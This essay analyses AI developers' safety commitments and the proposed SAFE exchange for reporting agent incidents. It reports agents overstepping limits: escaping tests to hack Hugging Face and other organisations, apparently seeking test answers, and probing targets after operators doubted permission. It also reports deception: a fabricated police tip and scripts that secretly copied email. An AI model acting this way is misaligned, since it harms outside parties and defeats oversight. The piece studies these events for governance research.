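Each developer gains by skipping precautions whatever the other does, so both end up with 30 when they could have had 50. At this speed, the model predicts such a conflict when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. Above that range, the danger is enough to make developers careful. Below it, both are better off racing, but only because the model counts just the developers' losses. If a disaster also hurt other people, taking precautions would be better for society at much lower levels of risk.

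Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other, before the race begins, that they will take precautions. The promise takes effect only if both make it. A developer that refuses to promise can take risks without punishment. If a developer promises and then cheats, either the other developer or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. When the other developer does the punishing, it slows itself down too.

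Whether punishment works depends heavily on how much it slows the punisher. Suppose the penalty slows a cheater by 1, from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5. An honest developer with a speed of 1 still wins the race if punishing slows it by 0.3, to 0.7, but loses if punishing slows it by 1, because it then stops completely. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whatever strategy is succeeding. Over much of the range in which developers' interests conflict, the most common strategy was to make the promise, keep it and punish anyone who broke it. But when punishing greatly slowed the punisher, some developers made the promise and broke it. Han and colleagues suggest that damaging a cheater's public reputation could be an effective penalty.

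The Forum does not appear to meet the model's condition. Its members promise to have safety processes, but they do not promise to take any particular precaution when a competitor is about to overtake them. The model also assumes that a developer can see whether its competitor is cheating. INPO's inspectors can find out how a nuclear plant runs, but neither the Forum's annual report nor its membership page mentions inspections or penalties for members that stop meeting the membership criteria.

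The members have one possible penalty for a company that breaks its promises, which is to stop sharing information with it. Losing the others' warnings about copying might hurt that company, but the others would lose its warnings too, so punishing it would also hurt them, as in the model. Expelling a founder would also embarrass the Forum, and the members may prefer to overlook a lapse, as Responsible Care's members did for years.

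The Forum also has no influence over a developer that never joined. In the model, even developers that would keep a promise skip precautions when their competitor refuses to make one. If Forum members reason the same way, xAI's absence could lead them to skip precautions as well.

Unlike the Forum, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is backed by a law. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act applies to developers whether they sign or not. According to the European Commission, signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Five of the Forum's six members signed that summer. Meta, the sixth, refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainties and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

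Meta's stated objection was about legal costs, and its behavior fits cost-benefit calculation. It joined the Forum, which requires little of Meta and has no power over it, but rejected a document that regulators could hold it to. Gap and Walmart made a similar choice in Bangladesh. xAI's split signature suggests that a general objection to safety rules did not keep it out of the Forum. Neither company's decision fits simple imitation, since both had seen their main competitors sign.

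American developers have recently made stronger promises. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that they agreed to set up internal controls, have outsiders assess them and report the results to a board committee. According to a White House statement reported in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of December and have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. xAI and Nvidia signed although they had stayed out of the Forum, which suggests that a request from the president influences them more than one from their competitors.

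The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could reduce their legal risk. A court could see an agreement to take precautions as an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow improvements, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver to discuss such steps. The Center for AI Safety thinks the accord might serve as such a waiver.

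OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning a new body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work in September, amid growing public fear of AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the launch is planned for the end of the year or early 2027. The body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. If that account is right, they were doing more than trying to keep the government out, and may have wanted rules that would also bind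 their competitors.

The new body is modeled on FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine a firm or expel it, and the threat is serious because federal law requires most brokers to belong. The AI companies have not said what powers their own body would have. Without a similar law, a developer facing a heavy penalty could resign and keep selling its models.

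## Companies backing a shared AI incident exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect confidential reports of accidents involving AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating computers themselves. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organizations including the chipmaker NVIDIA, proposed SAFE on August 4, 2026. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share some such information in confidence, but SAFE would also admit companies that use AI, host it or sell security for it.

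By early December 2026, SAFE had apparently not begun operating. Companies have backed a proposal, which is a much smaller commitment than handing over records of their own failures. Researchers can still ask why companies backed it and work out what each explanation predicts before any reports arrive.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

The best-known incident happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the models got onto the internet, exploited security flaws and reached limited private data at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the break-in to July 11 to 13 and suggests that the models were looking for the test's answers. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19.

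In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organizations during tests, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 disclosures of unauthorized actions by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October. About half of the incidents reached an outside party.

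Outsiders often learned of these incidents late. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered an agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google did not tell the public for nearly two months, until the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

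### What members would have to report

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, published the draft, which *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) credits to contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other alliance members. They propose confidential reports, analysis aimed at learning rather than blame, and neutral governance so that no single company controls the findings. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

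According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a member would have to report an incident if its AI system entered somebody else's system without authorization, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. Believing that the target was a simulation would not excuse a member from reporting, so Anthropic's incidents would count. Members would also report certain near misses, in which something went wrong without causing harm. They would have to preserve the evidence, including the agent's instructions, the steps it took and the credentials it used.

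Axios and Channel Dive, a trade news site, give the proposed deadlines.

| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organizations affected |
| 72 hours | Notify customers if there is a credible exposure of data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

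The Australian government would probably have heard sooner under these rules. But the public report is subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints", so a company's lawyers could delay it. Deadlines also don't help with incidents a company hasn't noticed. TechRadar reports that a fabricated tip an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July went undetected for 72 days.

SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend ways to prevent them. According to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026), SAFE's reviewers would ask whether a cloud or testing partner had undermined a safeguard that others relied on, as seems to have happened to Anthropic. They might recommend blocking agents' outgoing connections by default, or stopping an agent automatically whenever it is unclear what the agent may do.

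The draft gives companies no legal protection (a "safe harbor") for reporting incidents. The Linux Foundation compares SAFE to the confidential system through which NASA collects reports of aviation safety problems. In a commentary on the draft, TinyFish attributes that system's success to protections that SAFE lacks. NASA, not the aviation regulator, holds the reports and removes names before adding the reports to its database, and people who report qualify for a waiver of penalties. But under SAFE, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". SAFE would also offer no protection comparable to what American law gives companies that share data on cyberattacks.

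It looks particularly risky for a company to report that its agent kept probing after the operator became suspicious. Fischer and Presta point out that the main American hacking law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to find when an AI system acts by itself. But such a report records in writing that somebody had doubts and the agent continued, which a prosecutor or a plaintiff's lawyer would find useful.

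Companies would also get little in return for their own reports. Suppose, with imaginary figures, that reporting a near miss costs a company $100,000 in lawyers' time and legal risk, and saves each of 119 other members $10,000. Together, the others save $1.19 million, but the reporting company gains nothing because it already knows what happened. As with cyberattack reports, members could free ride by using others' reports without filing their own. The Linux Foundation says SAFE would not focus on enforcement, so a member might face no penalty for withholding reports.

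### Who backs the proposal and who stays away

In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed SAFE as a current request for comments. On the site, the alliance invites new members to contribute tools, work on shared standards and help shape guidance for policymakers, but doesn't ask them to report incidents. The figure of 120 organizations is therefore a count of alliance members, not of companies that have promised to report to SAFE.

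The software company GitLab joined in October. GitLab says in *Building AI security in the open* (2026) that security improves when many people can inspect and test a system, and that its customers want to choose between open and proprietary models. The announcement doesn't mention SAFE.

An NVIDIA executive told Axios that the proposal had met "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. This is plausible while no company is required to share anything. Mark Weatherford, NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, gave a similar answer in October when asked whether the alliance was only symbolic. According to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), he said its success depended on its participants and pointed to how many there were.

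Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, four of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, were not in the alliance at that time. They are also the four developers in TechRadar's count of incidents. Of the other two members, Microsoft was a founding partner of the alliance, and Amazon joined on the day the alliance proposed SAFE. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, contributed a coding agent around the launch, according to StorageReview. That contribution counts against the idea that the company stays out of the Forum because it avoids industry bodies in general.

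According to The Stack, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he declined because he worried that people would turn open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, into weapons. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all models instead. This explanation doesn't fit OpenAI or Google, because both have released open-weight models and signed a letter supporting them.

The absent developers Google, Anthropic and OpenAI do back another shared security project at the Linux Foundation, Akrites, according to Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*. But Akrites coordinates repairs to flaws in open-source software, while SAFE would collect accounts of what the developers' own agents did. The three companies are also planning their own standards body that would cover incident reporting, and may prefer one they control. Weatherford mentioned that hundreds of companies were waiting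 for the Linux Foundation to approve them, so a company's absence doesn't necessarily mean it refused to join.

### Why the proposal came in August

NVIDIA launched the alliance eight days before it proposed SAFE, and the launch had at least as much to do with open-weight models as with the July incidents. The Stack reports that the launch followed the release of Kimi-K3, a powerful open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Three days before the launch, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter arguing that such models were essential to American leadership in AI, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones*. The alliance opposes broad restrictions on open-weight models.

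Weatherford was open about wanting to influence legislation. He said NVIDIA was trying "to get in front of this conversation" as the White House and Congress discussed new rules for AI. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to care about those rules. If many companies run open-weight models themselves, more of them need chips, and NVIDIA depends less on a few large developers.

The Hugging Face breach helped companies make this argument. Red Hat, which sells open-source software and helped draft SAFE, wrote that proprietary models had caused the problem and open-weight models had been critical to resolving it. Most of NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes security tools and models from NVIDIA and other members. Another NVIDIA executive told Axios that an agent's "harness", the software through which it acts, could serve as its flight recorder,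 and NVIDIA offers such a harness. Many of these tools are free, but they can bring customers to a company's other products.

Commercial interest explains the alliance better than it explains SAFE, though. A company can promote open-weight models or sell security software without proposing that it report its own accidents within four business days. The draft also applies equally to open and proprietary systems, so it could hurt the reputation of the models NVIDIA wants to promote.

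A practical need for information fits SAFE better. Hugging Face helped write the draft within weeks of the break-in, and had an obvious interest in hearing about such incidents sooner. Existing ways of reporting security flaws also work poorly for agents. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that when a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have, there may be no faulty code to repair. He expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because the news doesn't cover agents that test a barrier and fail.

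Even so, most of the benefit would be shared, because SAFE would publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings that any company could use. A company can therefore want the exchange to exist but prefer not to report to it.

The threat to a shared reputation seems the weakest of the three explanations. If the July incidents had created a reputation commons like the chemical industry's, the developers whose agents caused them should have been among the first to join. Security companies may gain customers when people worry about agents. NVIDIA, Microsoft and companies that sell agents would lose business if customers came to distrust all agents, but in their public statements, the alliance's members stress defense and open technology more than public trust.

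### What OpenAI does on its own

OpenAI set up its own procedure in September, after outsiders exposed an incident it had not disclosed. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and promised a framework for disclosing such behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

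OpenAI published the framework on September 16, along with six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. Any employee can flag a case, which OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then review. The company promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve outside parties, take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership.

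For simple cases, OpenAI's process is faster than SAFE's 30 days for a public report. But SAFE focuses mainly on cases where agents affect outsiders, which OpenAI's fixed deadlines generally don't cover. OpenAI also decides for itself what counts as an incident and when an investigation is over. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, told CBS News that the process "remains internal and voluntary", though he considered it a step in the right direction.

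OpenAI has publicly disclosed at least one near miss. In November it reported that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient but never ran them. So a company doesn't need a collaboration to be open about its failures. SAFE could add a comparison across companies. If five developers each had one agent escape through the same kind of testing partner, none of them could see the pattern from its own records. A common definition would also make it harder for a company to look safer than its competitors by reporting less.

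OpenAI promised the framework a day after the researchers' report, which suggests that criticism influenced the company. Kai Chen, a research lead there, gave Fried and Sabin another reason, saying that there was no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards and that OpenAI hoped to inform future standards and regulations. A company that publishes its own rules first may spend less on compliance if later rules resemble them.

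### Pressure for mandatory reports

No U.S. federal law clearly requires companies to report such break-ins. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from the start of 2027. But Fischer and Presta write that all three states define these incidents narrowly and that no break-in so far has clearly met the definition. The European Union's AI Act may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach either. OpenAI reported it anyway, and the EU's AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

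*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, also notes that even when a company notifies the EU of an incident, the rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. Kara recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Kara also recommends that they specify what data developers must keep, require independent investigations of serious cases, make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it, and check that developers fix what went wrong.

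SAFE's draft already includes several of these measures, so companies could cite it as a reason not to pass a law. That argument will be weak while SAFE receives no reports. If governments adopt the recommendations anyway, members that joined to prevent a law will lose their reason to stay, but the exchange might still help them understand what they have to report.

Kara also recommends piloting safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports. These would remove much of the risk of reporting. If a government protected only reports that companies made through an approved exchange, only members would benefit, which would probably be a stronger reason to join than anything now in the draft. Singapore's October 2026 proposal for an international pilot could create both pressure and benefits, since it might lead other governments to expect reports and give participants information from more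 countries.

A body made up of companies would still miss some incidents. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) call for independent reporting that covers more than the largest developers. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Someone who runs such a model at home will not file a report with SAFE, even though the alliance promotes publicly available models.

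### What the first reports could reveal

If SAFE begins operating, the number of reports from each member will be more informative than the number of members. Researchers will have to adjust each company's count for how much it uses agents. Uber, for example, monitors more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, according to NVIDIA. If one session in a million produced a near miss, that would be about 73 a year. A company with that many sessions that reported none would have very safe agents, have poor monitoring or be withholding reports. Researchers should also separate reports about a member's own agents from reports about other companies' agents, because a security company can use reports about others to advertise its skills.

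Near-miss reports are the best evidence of whether a member takes a substantive part in the exchange. After a break-in, the victim may go public, so the company responsible has reason to report it whatever its motive for joining. Hardly anyone outside the company would know about an agent that tried to get into a system, was blocked and gave up. A member that regularly reports such cases in confidence is unlikely to be doing it for public approval. It may expect others to reciprocate, or its security staff may consider sharing part of their job. If SAFE published each member's total, though, some companies might file trivial near misses to appear open.

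The first lawsuit that uses a SAFE report as evidence would make reporting legally riskier for every member without changing what they learn from one another. Companies that weigh costs against benefits would then probably report less or leave, especially if they run many agents and could lose a lot in court. Those that joined for appearances would more likely remain members but stop sending reports that could be used against them.
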